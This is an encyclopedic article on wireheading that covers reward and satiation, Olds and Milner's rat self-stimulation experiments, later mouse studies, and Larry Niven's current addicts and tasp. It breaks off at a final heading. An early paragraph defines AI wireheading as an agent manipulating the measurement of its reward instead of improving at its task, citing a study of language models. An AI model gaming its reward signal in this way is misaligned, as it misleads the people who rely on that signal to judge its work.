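# Wireheading: direct stimulation of the brain's reward system, in science fiction, experiment and philosophy

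## What is wireheading?

Wireheading is the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system, so that a person gets reward without doing any of the things that normally bring it. In its original form, an implanted wire delivers an electric current to the brain. The word calls to mind someone sitting in a chair with a wire in the skull, smiling and wanting nothing else. Larry Niven described such a person in his 1969 science-fiction novella *Death by Ecstasy*. In Los angeles in 2123, an apartment manager finds a tenant dead in an armchair, with a month's beard, a fixed grin, and a cord running from the top of his head to a wall socket. He has starved, although he could have phoned the supermarket on the third floor and had food sent up.

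In every use of the word, wireheading means producing reward by acting directly on the system that registers it, instead of by doing what normally brings it. In fiction, a wirehead, or in Niven's phrase a current addict, is a person who habitually takes current through an implanted wire. The word also covers real brain stimulation, which goes back to the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner let rats work for current to their own brains. Researchers call that arrangement self-stimulation. In artificial intelligence, an agent wireheads when it manipulates the measurement of its reward instead of getting better at the task, a definition given in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025).

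Some writers use the word more broadly. The wireheading entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, first defines it as applying electric current to the brain's reward or pleasure centre, but also allows a wider sense that covers any method of producing "counterfeit utility" by directly maximising a good feeling. The wider sense assumes an answer to a disputed question, because anyone who thinks that only good feeling matters would not consider this utility counterfeit. The same entry mentions evidence that reward is distinct from pleasure, so a wire might keep a person pressing the button without making them feel good. For this reason, the definition above refers only to reward.

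### Reward, pleasure and satiation in one meal

An everyday example can illustrate most of the terms used to discuss wireheading. A woman walking home hungry smells frying onions outside a restaurant she has never tried. She goes in, eats and enjoys the meal. The following week, she takes the same street home.

The meal has *reinforced* her choice of route. Reinforcement is any consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, whether or not anyone enjoys it; the evidence for it is what she does next week, not what she says about the food. Meals tend to reinforce in two ways at once, as *Motivation States for Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior* (2020) explains with the case of a hungry rat. Food takes away the pangs of hunger, which psychologists call negative reinforcement, and it tastes good, which they call positive reinforcement. ("Negative" refers to the removal of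 something unpleasant and has nothing to do with punishment.)

A *reward* is an event or signal that reinforces behaviour and that an agent will work for. In *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010), the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz adds that rewards make an animal approach and consume them, teach it to do so again, count as good outcomes in economic decisions, and engage positive emotions. His definition includes money and beautiful things as well as food and sex. A restaurant dinner has all of these effects, but it is unclear whether stimulation through a wire in the brain produces positive emotion, so it is safer to define reward by its effect on behaviour and treat pleasure as a separate question. A later review, *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* (2024), makes a similar distinction. It attributes some of the confusion about "reward"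 to the word's everyday familiarity, and separates pleasure, learning and motivation while acknowledging that they are connected.

In the example, the smell of food draws the woman through the door, and she feels pleasure while the food is in her mouth. Psychologists call the pull *wanting* and the pleasure *liking*. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) recalls that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues thought the two were aspects of the same thing, and that their own work on rats forced them to give up the idea. He puts 'wanting' in quotation marks when he means the pull alone, which can act on people who have no conscious desire for the thing or have decided against it. For example, someone may reach for the bread basket again after resolving to stop.

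*Motivation* is the state of working towards a reward that has not yet come. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), Edmund Rolls distinguishes it from emotion by timing: the woman is motivated before the plate arrives, and has an emotion once it has arrived or failed to arrive. Theorists have disagreed about what drives her while she waits. For much of the twentieth century, Berridge writes, they thought of hunger as an unpleasant state that drives an animal to act, and of reward as relief from it. Most have since moved to theories on which the food attracts her and hunger makes it more attractive. This matters for wireheading because, if reward were only the relief of a bodily need, it would be hard to see why anyone would work for an electric current that relieves no such need.

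*Satiation* is the fall in a reward's appeal as more of it is consumed, and researchers can follow it in single brain cells. Rolls describes one such experiment in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (2023). A neuron in a macaque's orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that represents how rewarding things are, fired at the taste of glucose while the animal was hungry. As the experimenters fed the macaque glucose, the neuron's response to it fell to zero. The neuron kept responding to blackcurrant juice, which the animal still found rewarding. People notice the same effect when they are full after a meal but want dessert. Satiation also has a broader form. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* (Cassidy and Tong, 2017) reviews evidence that the body's hunger signals make the brain's reward system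 more sensitive and its satiety signals make it less sensitive.

Satiation limits enjoyment, but it also leaves time for other activities. The desire for food drops after a meal, so a person gets up from the table and turns to sleep, company or work. If the desire for a reward never dropped, people would have no such break in which to turn to other things.

### Drugs and simulated worlds

People often explain wireheading by comparing it to heroin, and under a broad definition a drug that acts on the reward system is a case of it. But a drug travels through the blood to the whole body, takes time to arrive and wears off at its own rate, whereas electric current acts on the tissue around the tip of the wire and starts and stops with a switch. A person dependent on an illegal drug also has to keep finding money and a seller. This can take energy and cunning, so much of the person's ordinary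 motivation survives, though it is now directed at the habit. Niven's addict needs only a wall socket, and once the wire is in place almost nothing remains to be done. This makes the wirehead a purer case for argument than any drug user.

A simulated world supplies false events, and the reward system responds to them much as it would to real ones. In the best-known version, the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, a person floats in a tank and seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. The user still wants things, makes plans and is pleased when they appear to work. Wireheading instead changes only the reward and leaves events as they were. A wirehead may know that he is in a small room with a cord in his head. He need not have any false beliefs about the world, so whatever is wrong with his situation need not be deception.

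A machine like Nozick's could include wireheading, but it is useful to distinguish the two because people's reasons for refusing one may not apply to the other. Someone might object to the machine because the friends in it are not real. That objection does not apply to a person who stimulates their brain's reward system for an hour in the evening and then phones an actual friend.

### The argument for motivational collapse

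The stories take it that nobody gets as far as the telephone. Behind that expectation lies an argument, which writers of fiction seldom set out in steps:

1. Reward guides behaviour because it normally comes only from useful acts, such as finding food and eating it.
2. The current delivers reward without those acts.
3. The current outcompetes every other reward.
4. The current does not satiate.

Therefore a person with free access to the current stops doing everything else, including what keeps that person alive.

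The state described in the conclusion may be called *motivational collapse*. The wirehead may still want the current intensely, but the range of things he will act for has collapsed.

The first premise is a common starting point in neuroscience. Schultz begins *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) by saying that the brain's most important job is to ensure survival and reproduction, that the body needs certain substances for this, and that the foods and liquids containing them take effort to obtain. An animal that finds these foods and liquids rewarding will make the effort. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) states the first two premises together as background to an experiment on artificial agents. He writes that hunger is tuned so that relieving it usually serves the organism, and that an intervention that relieves the drive directly can bypass that purpose. "Usually" is accurate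 because natural rewards sometimes mislead too. The premise requires only that they be reliable enough for an animal that follows them to stay alive.

These two premises show only that something can be rewarding without being useful. Saccharin satisfies both. It tastes sweet like sugar but lacks the calories that made sweetness worth seeking, and people who put it in their coffee carry on with their lives. To conclude that the man in the armchair will die, the argument also needs claims about how rewarding the current is and how long it stays that rewarding.

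The claim about strength is demanding, because collapse follows only if the current stays more attractive than food even when the user is as hungry as a person can get. Hunger makes food more attractive, and thirst does the same for water, so the pull of the neglected reward grows for as long as the user sits there. If the current becomes less attractive than food even briefly, the user gets up, eats something and comes back. The user would survive this, though it would be a serious habit and might well ruin their life.

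Premise 4 rules out another way of escape, which is satiation. If the current were overwhelmingly attractive for six hours and then lost its appeal, as glucose did for the macaque, the user would stop, look after their neglected body, and return to the wire later. Laboratory researchers consider the absence of satiation a practical advantage of electrical reward. *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (2017) recommends it over sugar pellets partly because a rat may fill up on pellets during a session, and *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model* (2013) states that subjects do not become satiated and will work tirelessly when the reward is strong. The premise comes from observations like these, but they concern animals in experimental sessions, and the argument needs the claim to hold for people over weeks.

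A reward that never sated would not be dangerous for that reason alone, either. Some people can listen to music all day without tiring of it, but they still eat, because the music is not strong enough to stop them and they can cook while it plays. The argument therefore needs a premise beyond the four, that taking the current excludes other activity, either because the user must stay connected to a socket or because the effect leaves no attention for anything else. It also assumes that the user does not look ahead. A person who foresaw the danger might put the wire on a timer or give a friend the key, and the strength of the current at the moment of use would then matter less.

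Niven's fiction assumes all of this from the start. *Novella Review* (2025), which discusses the story under its original title, "The Organleggers", describes current addicts as people who can barely function and who must have known when they had the device fitted that addiction was inevitable. The death in the armchair turns out to be murder, but the plot works only if readers believe that a current addict might sit and starve. Spider Robinson's later stories start from much the same belief. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* extends the argument to forecasts about whole populations, in which people might stop working, having children and even caring for their own health because wireheading "is not self-limiting". The same passage also raises the possibility that life might become more interesting instead.

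In fiction, an author can stipulate that a device is irresistible. In reality, each premise could be false, or true only of certain places in the brain or certain circumstances, and most can be tested fairly directly. An experimenter can let a hungry animal choose between a food tray and a lever that delivers current, and record which it chooses and for how long. To test for satiation, the experimenter can leave the lever connected for a day or two and count the presses. It is harder to learn from a rat whether the current delivers the same thing as a meal or only the part that keeps an animal coming back. Human subjects help here because they can describe the experience. The first premise is partly philosophical, because it depends on whether reward has any purpose besides steering behaviour towards useful acts.

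## What did animals do when they could stimulate their own brains?

In the early 1950s many psychologists still believed that all reward is relief from a need. James Olds, a young psychologist who had come to McGill University in Montreal to learn experimental work, doubted it. Years later, in Caltech's *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, he traced his experiment to misreading the title of a talk by Neal Miller, the theory's chief defender. He thought for a moment that Miller would reward animals by switching on a current in their brains, but Miller was using the current to distress them.

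### The misplaced electrode

Olds was aiming for the reticular formation of the midbrain, which helps control sleep, but missed. His account in *Scientific American*, which HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints at length, describes a large box with corners lettered A to D. Whenever the rat went to corner A, Olds gave its brain a mild shock. The rat kept coming back, then wandered off and fell asleep. On the second day it seemed even more interested in corner A. Olds and his colleagues attributed this to curiosity until they tried to lure the rat away. They gave it a shock for each step toward corner B, and it got there within five minutes. After that, they could send it almost anywhere in the box.

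According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), Olds went home and announced a real discovery that "would not evaporate the next day". Peter Milner, who was teaching him the technique, had seen rats avoid the current and at first suspected that this animal was abnormal, according to Barbara (2019), in *Olds et Milner*. He asked for a check, and an X-ray showed the electrode in the septal area, towards the front of the brain. In attempts to repeat the result with electrodes aimed near the original point, some rats sought the current and others avoided it, so Olds and Milner needed to map where each response occurred.

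### The 1954 paper

For the mapping, Olds and Milner used a Skinner box, a small enclosure with a lever that sent current into the rat's brain at each press. They implanted electrodes in 15 male rats, let them recover for three days, and set each rat's voltage between 0.5 and 5 volts, just high enough to noticeably affect its behaviour. Each day they tested the rats for three hours with the current on and then half an hour with it off, so that each rat served as its own control. Afterwards they killed the rats and examined the brains under a microscope to see where each electrode had been. The student notes in SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* reproduce the method and results.

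They divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted an interval as responding if the rat pressed at least once, as NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains. The results for the first six hours with current were these:

| Electrode site | Rats | Time responding, current on | Time responding, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
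| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The septal rats pressed the lever most of the time while it delivered current and largely stopped when it did not. However, the two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay station for hearing, pressed only when the current was off, which suggests that the current there was unpleasant or at least something to avoid. The two tegmental rats behaved so differently from each other that their results support no conclusion about that site.

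Olds and Milner called the control that septal stimulation gave them over the animals "extreme", and possibly greater than that of any reward in earlier animal experiments. This was a strong claim to base on four rats. Their scoring also didn't account for speed, so a rat that pressed twice a minute could score as high as one that pressed twice a second. The first animal in the Skinner box pressed steadily but not frantically, about once every five seconds.

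Rats pressed much faster for stimulation at some other sites. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reported on a larger series in which rats trod on a pedal for a shock of at most half a second. With no current, a rat hit the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, mostly by accident while looking out of the box, and five times an hour or less after that. Electrodes in the front of the forebrain produced about 200 presses an hour, and those in the anterior hypothalamus 400 to 1,100. In the posterior hypothalamus, deeper and further back, rates of around 5,000 were common, and in one part of the tegmentum they reached 7,000, or nearly two presses a second. In an early sample of 76 electrode positions, rats sought stimulation at 36 and avoided it at 11. These results were hard to reconcile with any theory in which reward is always a reduction in stimulation, because the animals worked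 to increase it in a large part of the brain.

The title of the 1954 paper referred only to "positive reinforcement". Pressing rates alone cannot establish that the rats felt pleasure. But Barbara notes that *The Montreal Gazette* announced that same year that McGill had found the brain's pleasure area. Olds adopted the idea himself in a *Scientific American* article, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (Olds, 1956). According to its subheading, rats could gratify hunger, thirst and sex with electricity. In *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, Norgren (2015) still credits Olds and Milner with having "brought pleasure into the brain".

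### How much the rats would put up with

Colleagues had less exciting explanations. The current may have merely agitated a large animal in a small box, where almost any movement would hit the pedal. Or each shock may have left something like an itch, which the next shock relieved.

Olds answered both objections with a maze. He trained two groups of rats, all deprived of food for 24 hours, to run to a goal box, one group for food and the other for current. By the end, the rats running for current were as fast as those running for food. The strongest evidence comes from the first run of each day, before the rats had received any current. That run took more than 100 seconds on average on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 on the following days. Neither objection explains this improvement, because the rats had received no shock since the day before that could have left them with an itch,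 and agitation would not make them better at a maze overnight.

To measure how strongly the stimulation attracted a rat, Olds put a lever at each end of a box and an electrified grid between them. The rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, and then had to cross the grid for three more at the other. He raised the shock to its feet until it refused to cross. Well-fed rats running for current endured far stronger shocks than rats running for food after a day without any, and Olds estimated that the current could attract a rat with at least twice the force of a day's hunger. According to the Caltech article, rats would accept four times as much foot shock for the current as a hungry rat would for food. The article does not give the electrode locations, which matter a good deal given how widely the pressing rates varied.

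### Did they press until they died?

Most parts of the popular story that rats pressed the lever until they died appear in Olds's own writing, though he never quite put them together that way. In his 1956 article, a rat that had gone 24 hours without food enters a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. It gets current halfway down the right arm, stops there, and never goes on to the food. The 1958 paper adds that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept responding "as long as physiological endurance permitted". Textbooks repeated the most striking figures, and Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* describes some rats pressing for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour.

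The 48-hour record that Olds printed with the phrase about endurance shows that the rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then woke up and started again. Without that record, the phrase sounds as if the rat died.

In the Caltech article, Olds describes a different experiment, in which rats could feed for only 45 minutes a day, just long enough for a meal that kept them healthy. When the experimenter offered brain stimulation in the same box, they gave up food almost entirely and "would have died of starvation but for the benign intervention of the experimenter".

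In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy published an experiment in which rats had a short daily session with one lever for food and another for brain stimulation, and no food at other times. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent the session pressing for current and lost weight to the point of starvation. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, where self-stimulation was first discovered, kept pressing for food even though they could also press for current.

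A year earlier, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had removed the time limit. They gave rats continuous access to rewarding stimulation, food and water. The rats pressed a great deal, but they also ate, slept and maintained their weight.

The two results are compatible because the rats had different opportunities to eat. In the short session, a rat has to stop stimulating itself to use the food lever, and once the session ends it cannot eat until the next day. A rat that prefers current to food for just those 45 minutes misses the whole day's meal, and if it does this every day it starves. A rat with both levers available around the clock can have the same preference for most of the day and still survive, provided it stops now and then for long enough to eat. The short-session experiments therefore support the claim that a hungry animal can prefer current to food, at least at some stimulation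 sites. They do not show that this preference would last until the animal died, because the rats had no chance to eat later in the day.

A more recent paper, *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015), goes too far in the other direction. It concludes that its results refute the old idea that stimulation trumps the need to eat. The experimenters continuously stimulated rats' medial forebrain bundle, the tract through the hypothalamus that supports some of the most intense self-stimulation, for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, levelled off within one to three weeks and then gained steadily while the current was still on. But they did not control the current and gave up nothing by going to the food, so the result shows only that rats can eat normally during stimulation, not what they do when they have to choose between the two.

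Hunger did not always draw animals away from stimulation, because at some sites it made both food and the current more attractive. At a weak current of 10 microamperes, one of Olds's rats pressed three times as often when hungry as when full, but the difference disappeared at stronger currents. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) found that every animal in which stimulation set off eating also stimulated itself at a high rate, and that food deprivation often raised the rate further. At other sites the relevant appetite was sexual. One castrated male with an electrode in the caudate nucleus ignored even 55 microamperes when its testosterone was low, but responded well to 15 after an injection. It is therefore somewhat misleading to speak of a single "reward system", since the electrode's location determines which drives compete with the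 current and which make it more attractive.

### Extinction, priming and satiation

Although animals can prefer the current to food, they stop working for it surprisingly soon after it is switched off. This fading of a behaviour that no longer brings its reward is called *extinction*, and in self-stimulation it can take less than a minute. When Olds switched off the current after half an hour, his first Skinner-box rat pressed about seven times and went to sleep. A single free shock, which Olds called an "hors d'oeuvre" and researchers call *priming*, set it pressing again. *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* (Ilango, Kesner and colleagues, 2014) reports the same quick extinction in mice that stimulate their dopamine neurons with light, a newer method.

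C. I. Howarth and J. A. Deutsch proposed in 1962 that each burst of current both rewards the press before it and creates an urge for another, which soon fades unless more current renews it. On this account, a stimulated rat soon loses its urge when the current stops, whereas a hungry rat stays hungry when the food runs out. This would explain priming, since the free shock restores the urge.

It cannot be the whole explanation, because the maze rats ran straight to the goal each morning without a free shock to get them started. Rats will also press many times without reward to get proper access to the current. According to Olds, they would press one pedal as many as 100 times to reach a second one that delivered stimulation, and in 1965 Pliskoff, Wright and Hawkins got rats to press 200 times in a similar arrangement. Animals quickly stop pressing a lever that has just gone dead, but their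 interest in the current can last days longer, or weeks in some of the mouse experiments below.

Satiation also varies with the site. Olds compared how rats pressed the pedal when they had it for one hour a day and for 24 hours. Rats with an electrode in the hypothalamus kept up the same rate and stopped only to sleep. One rat with a septal electrode made about 1,000 responses whether it had an hour or a whole day, becoming sated as an animal does with food. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, used a more selective method and found a pattern like the hypothalamic one. Their mice pressed for light that activated dopamine neurons, and this pressing, unlike pressing for food, did not decline with satiation.

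Yet an animal can keep pressing for hours without wanting the strongest current available. Larry Stein and Oakley Ray gave rats two levers that delivered the same burst of stimulation, but one also raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. A rat that wanted the strongest current would have kept pressing the first. In Purdue University Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1*, two rats switched between the levers and kept the current within a narrow range, one for six hours and the other for four. Similarly, when Rossi and colleagues changed the number of presses needed for each stimulation, their mice adjusted their pressing as if to maintain a certain rate of reward.

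The ceiling may exist because a stronger current spreads further. Olds found that pressing dipped as he raised the current in the middle of the hypothalamus, and he inferred that the current had reached neighbouring cells with a punishing effect. If so, the rats were avoiding that effect rather than sated with reward, and a more precise wire might remove the ceiling.

### Current against sugar

Ordinary rewards can compete with brain stimulation, which suggests that stimulation is not a wholly different kind of reward. In experiments published in 1994, Peter Shizgal of Concordia University in Montreal and Kent Conover let rats work for either a sugar solution or stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus. The rats chose the stimulation when the current was strong and the sugar when the current was weak enough. When sugar and stimulation were offered together, the sugar added to the value of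 the stimulation.

A rat that prefers current with sugar to current alone seems to be combining the values of the two rewards, whereas one that merely switches between them might be responding to whichever grabs its attention. Combining them suggests that the brain at some point weighs both on the same scale. If so, a rat chooses current over food for the same reason it chooses a large meal over a small one, and its choice in a particular case depends on the size of each reward.

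How much time a rat spends stimulating itself also depends on how much work each burst takes. Shizgal's later method, the reward-mountain model, measures this time as the experimenter varies both the strength of the current and the work required. When the current is strong and the work is easy, the rat spends nearly all of its time on stimulation. As the work increases or the current weakens, it goes back to resting, grooming and exploring, which have their own value to the rat. The frantic rats of the 1950s mostly needed only one easy press for each burst of a strong current.

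### Mice, light and foot shocks

An electric current excites whatever cells are near the tip of the electrode. Since the 2000s, researchers have been able to target one type of neuron by making it sensitive to light and delivering light through an optical fibre. Christian Lüscher's group at the University of Geneva did this with dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain. Dopamine is a chemical messenger with a large role in learning from reward and in addiction.

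In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (2015), Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues report that all the mice readily learned to stimulate their own mesolimbic dopamine neurons. After weeks without access, a cue that had accompanied the stimulation made them seek it again. The experimenters then paired the stimulation with a mild electric shock to the feet. Some mice gave up the stimulation, but others continued. Those that continued had overexcitable neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, and reducing activity in this region made them less persistent.

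The 2015 experiment had reduced persistence by quieting this whole region, but it was still unclear what had changed in the mice that carried on. *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (Pascoli, 2018) found that these mice had lastingly stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions. When the experimenters strengthened these connections in mice that had given up, those mice began pressing compulsively despite the shocks. Weakening them in persistent mice had the opposite effect.

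It does not explain why the groups differed even though the mice were genetically identical and had all received the same kind of reward. Lüscher said in Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) that this was the next question, and one suggestion was that each animal's experiences had changed how its genes worked. The same laboratory found a similar split when mice took cocaine instead of stimulating their brains with light. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues, 2022) reports that only a fraction persisted under threat of shock, and that those mice had similar changes in the striatum.

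Researchers disagree about how to interpret the persistent mice. One view of addiction, supported by human and animal studies, is that habit takes over as the front of the brain loses control. The Geneva results instead point to a connection from the front of the brain that has grown stronger, as if the animal were pursuing a goal it now overvalues. *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, a review Lüscher co-wrote, suggests that the two views may describe different stages, seeking a drug and taking it. To separate the stages in mice, Harada, Pascoli and colleagues trained the animals to perform one action to gain access to the stimulation and another to receive it (*Corticostriatal Activity Driving Compulsive Reward Seeking*).

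Newer work has found the same division between the two kinds of mouse. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (2026), mice received a half-second foot shock with every third burst of light during daily one-hour tests over three days. An algorithm that grouped the mice by behaviour, without preset labels, again found one cluster that quickly cut back and another that carried on. Before the shocks began, both groups would make about the same number of responses for a single burst before quitting, so the persistent mice had not simply valued the stimulation more from the start. The study also implicates the superior colliculus, a midbrain area involved in reacting to threats.

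Another possibility is that dopamine activity interferes with learning about the harm itself. *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning* (2026) describes rats with two levers, one of which brought shocks. The experimenters used a drug to activate some rats' dopamine neurons during the first sessions with shocks. While the drug was acting, these rats pressed both levers less. On later days without it, they used the safe lever as much as the other rats did, but they avoided the dangerous one less and took many more shocks. The treated group had only five rats, and none of them was stimulating its own brain. Still, an animal in a self-stimulation experiment is shocked just when its dopamine neurons are most active, so some of those that keep pressing may never have properly learned that the lever brings shocks.

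## Where does the word come from, and what did Larry Niven do with the idea?

About fifteen years after the experiments on rats, Larry Niven imagined the electrode in a human brain. His novella "The Organleggers" appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969. That same year, his collection *The Shape of Space* reprinted it under the title "Death by Ecstasy", according to SF Encyclopedia's *Organlegging*. The first title refers to the illegal trade in human organs, which takes up much of the story, and the second refers to the wire, which is the murder weapon.

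### The man in room 1809

Gil Hamilton is a detective with ARM, the police force of the United Nations. The Los Angeles police phone him about a body because the dead man's papers list him as next of kin. The dead man is Owen Jennison, with whom Hamilton spent three years mining rocks in the asteroid belt, whose inhabitants call themselves Belters. Hamilton returned to Earth after losing an arm, and as far as he knew, Owen was still in space.

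The room makes no sense to him. In the opening pages, which AbeBooks reproduces, he finds a set of street clothes, a paper shirt, a pair of shoes and an overnight case, all new. Belters own very little but guard what they have, so he expects at least a souvenir, such as a phial of dust from Mars. He can't imagine Owen choosing to live in a windowless room in a tower of identical ones, or killing himself. The Los Angeles detective, Julio Ordaz, suggests that Owen "didn't notice his surroundings". Owen has a droud in his skull, the small transformer that feeds a current addict's wire.

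Ordaz's remark shows how current addiction can explain away the usual clues in a detective story. Missing keepsakes and an unlikely address would normally suggest that somebody had staged the scene, but a current addict might not care where he lived or what he owned. If a man starved beside a kitchen and a working phone, the police would usually look for signs that someone had tied him up, but a droud would keep him there without restraints. Hamilton has only his knowledge of Owen to go on, and he doesn't believe Owen would have had the plug fitted.

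He is right. The blogger mtvessel, in *Good Science, Bad Characters*, explains that the man who sold the plug is a contact of one of the city's chief organleggers. This is Loren, whose gang Hamilton was already investigating when the phone rang. The gang wanted Owen dead, and it had him wired and left him to starve so that his death would look like another addict's. Loren captures Hamilton too. Hamilton uses his psychic power, an invisible third arm that can move objects, to reach into Loren's chest and stop his heart.

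The murderers have to hold Owen by force only until the current takes effect. After that he stays in the chair without restraint, and they can leave the building. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, had told Niven that science fiction and mystery could not be combined, according to a reader's comment under *Novella Review*. The usual worry is that an author can invent a gadget in the last chapter to explain everything. Niven avoids this by showing the gadget at once, with its cord running to the wall, but he holds back the fact that it can be forced on someone.

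The plot assumes that willpower can keep a person from taking up the wire but does little to help them give it up. Hamilton is suspicious because he thinks a man as tough as Owen would never have started. The murder works because even a man that tough cannot stop once he has the wire.

The animal evidence only partly supports the second belief. Owen had a kitchen and a phone around the clock, so he was more like the rats with constant access to food, which survived, than the rats that starved. mtvessel describes the plug as short-circuited, so his current may have been unusually strong. If it was, his death does not show what an ordinary addict does with an ordinary droud.

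Water is also a problem, because Owen has a month's growth of beard and nobody lives for a month without drinking. Unless he stopped shaving well before he sat down for good, either someone brought him water or he got up to fetch it. If he fetched it himself, the current kept him from eating but not from drinking, which doesn't fit the picture of a man who wants nothing else.

### Consent and blame

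In the story, the law strictly protects tenants' privacy. The manager needs a judge's permit to use his passkey, and two weeks' unpaid rent would not have been enough for an eviction, so Owen has time to starve undisturbed. The law gives people's bodies much less protection. Demand for transplants is so high that, according to *Novella Review*, the government imposes the death penalty for fairly minor offences in order to harvest the criminals' organs. Organleggers murder people to meet the rest of the demand.

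People in Niven's world generally think current addicts have only themselves to blame, since anyone who has the operation knows that addiction will follow. This resembles an old legal maxim that no wrong is done to a person who consents.

The weakness of this reasoning is that it treats one decision as consent to everything that follows. A person who agrees to a dangerous climb can usually turn back when the weather changes, but if addiction to the wire really is inevitable, the addict cannot. His consent on the day of the operation then has to justify a death weeks later that he may not have pictured. The argument that adults are entitled to make irreversible choices applies only if the person really did choose, and the public in the story infers that he did from the plug.

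The murderers exploit that inference. A plug that surgeons implant by force looks the same as one the owner paid for, so the gang hardly needs an alibi as long as everyone assumes that addicts chose the implant. Hamilton questions the assumption only because he knew Owen for years. If Owen had listed no next of kin, the police would probably have closed the case as a voluntary death.

*Novella Review* notes that dying this way would not have been painful for Owen. The reader still has no doubt that Loren's gang has done him a terrible wrong. The story has moral force without suffering because the gang took away Owen's control over his own life, and then his life, while making him feel good.

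### Who first wrote "wirehead"?

Reference works often credit Niven with coining the word in this story. Wordnik, an online dictionary, quotes a 2022 article under the name of Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the future of humanity, which states that the word "is first coined" in "Death by Ecstasy". But when Niven introduces the droud in the opening pages, he calls it "a current addict's transformer". "Current addict" is a plain description with a small pun. "Wirehead" is slang, formed like "pothead" and "acidhead", which drug users already used in the 1960s.

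The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, which arranges words by the date of their earliest known use, does not support the credit. It dates "organlegging" to 1969, so someone had searched that year's science fiction for new words, probably including this story. Yet it has no entry for "wirehead" under 1969 or any year up to 1974. This is weak evidence, because such dictionaries depend on readers to notice words and send in quotations, and a reader who noticed "organlegging" might have passed over a slang word like "wirehead".

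The fan-written Larry Niven Wiki treats current addicts and wireheads as the same people, citing *Flatlander*, a 1995 collection of the Gil Hamilton stories, and the 1979 novel *The Ringworld Engineers*. The collection is too late to show which word Niven was using in 1969, when the earliest of its stories appeared. The novel is better evidence because Niven uses "wirehead" in its first chapter.

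Niven had published the idea by January 1969 and the word by 1979. It remains unsettled whether "wirehead" occurs later in the 1969 story or first appeared in the ten years between, though a single dated quotation would decide it. The origin of "wireheading" is even less certain, because English speakers turn nouns into activities so easily that several people could have coined it independently.

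### The tasp

Niven's next major use of the idea, in *Ringworld* (1970), was the tasp, a device that stimulates another person's pleasure centre from a distance, without surgery. In the novel, four explorers travel to an artificial ring around a distant star, and one of them carries a tasp. On Earth, people fire tasps at strangers from hiding, which they call "making someone's day" in slang.

The phrase makes the tasp sound like a gift. The stranger on the park bench feels a burst of joy, pays nothing and comes to no obvious harm. But the person with the tasp has stimulated the stranger's brain without asking, and the stranger had no chance to refuse. Niven's characters regard this as a violation even though the victim enjoys it. In this respect it resembles Owen's murder, on a far smaller scale. Another danger is that someone who has felt the tasp may go looking for a permanent wire.

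The explorer with the tasp is Nessus, a member of a species of two-headed plant-eaters who consider cowardice a virtue. The device is surgically implanted in him. One of his companions is Speaker-to-Animals, a kzin, which is a large, warlike, catlike alien. When Speaker turns on the others, Nessus uses the tasp, and Speaker feels such bliss that he stops attacking. Speaker gives up the fight after Nessus explains that he will use the tasp again whenever Speaker makes it necessary. If that happens too often, Speaker will come to depend on the tasp, which he could get only by killing Nessus.

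As reinforcement, this ought to backfire, because Nessus delivers an enormous reward immediately after an attack. A rat in Speaker's position would learn to attack as often as possible.

Speaker stops because he foresees what he would become after enough of these rewards, and his pride makes that future unbearable. The threat therefore works only on a creature that can compare what it wants now with what it would want later, and that cares about the difference. It would also stop working once Nessus carried it out, since an addicted Speaker would have every reason to provoke him.

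Later in the novel, Nessus uses the tasp more simply, to make Halrloprillalar, a woman the explorers meet on the ring, cooperative. This is ordinary training by reward, and it works without her having to fear or foresee anything. Niven had now described direct reward as a gift, an assault and a means of control, in each case with someone other than the recipient controlling the stimulation.

### Louis Wu gives up the wire

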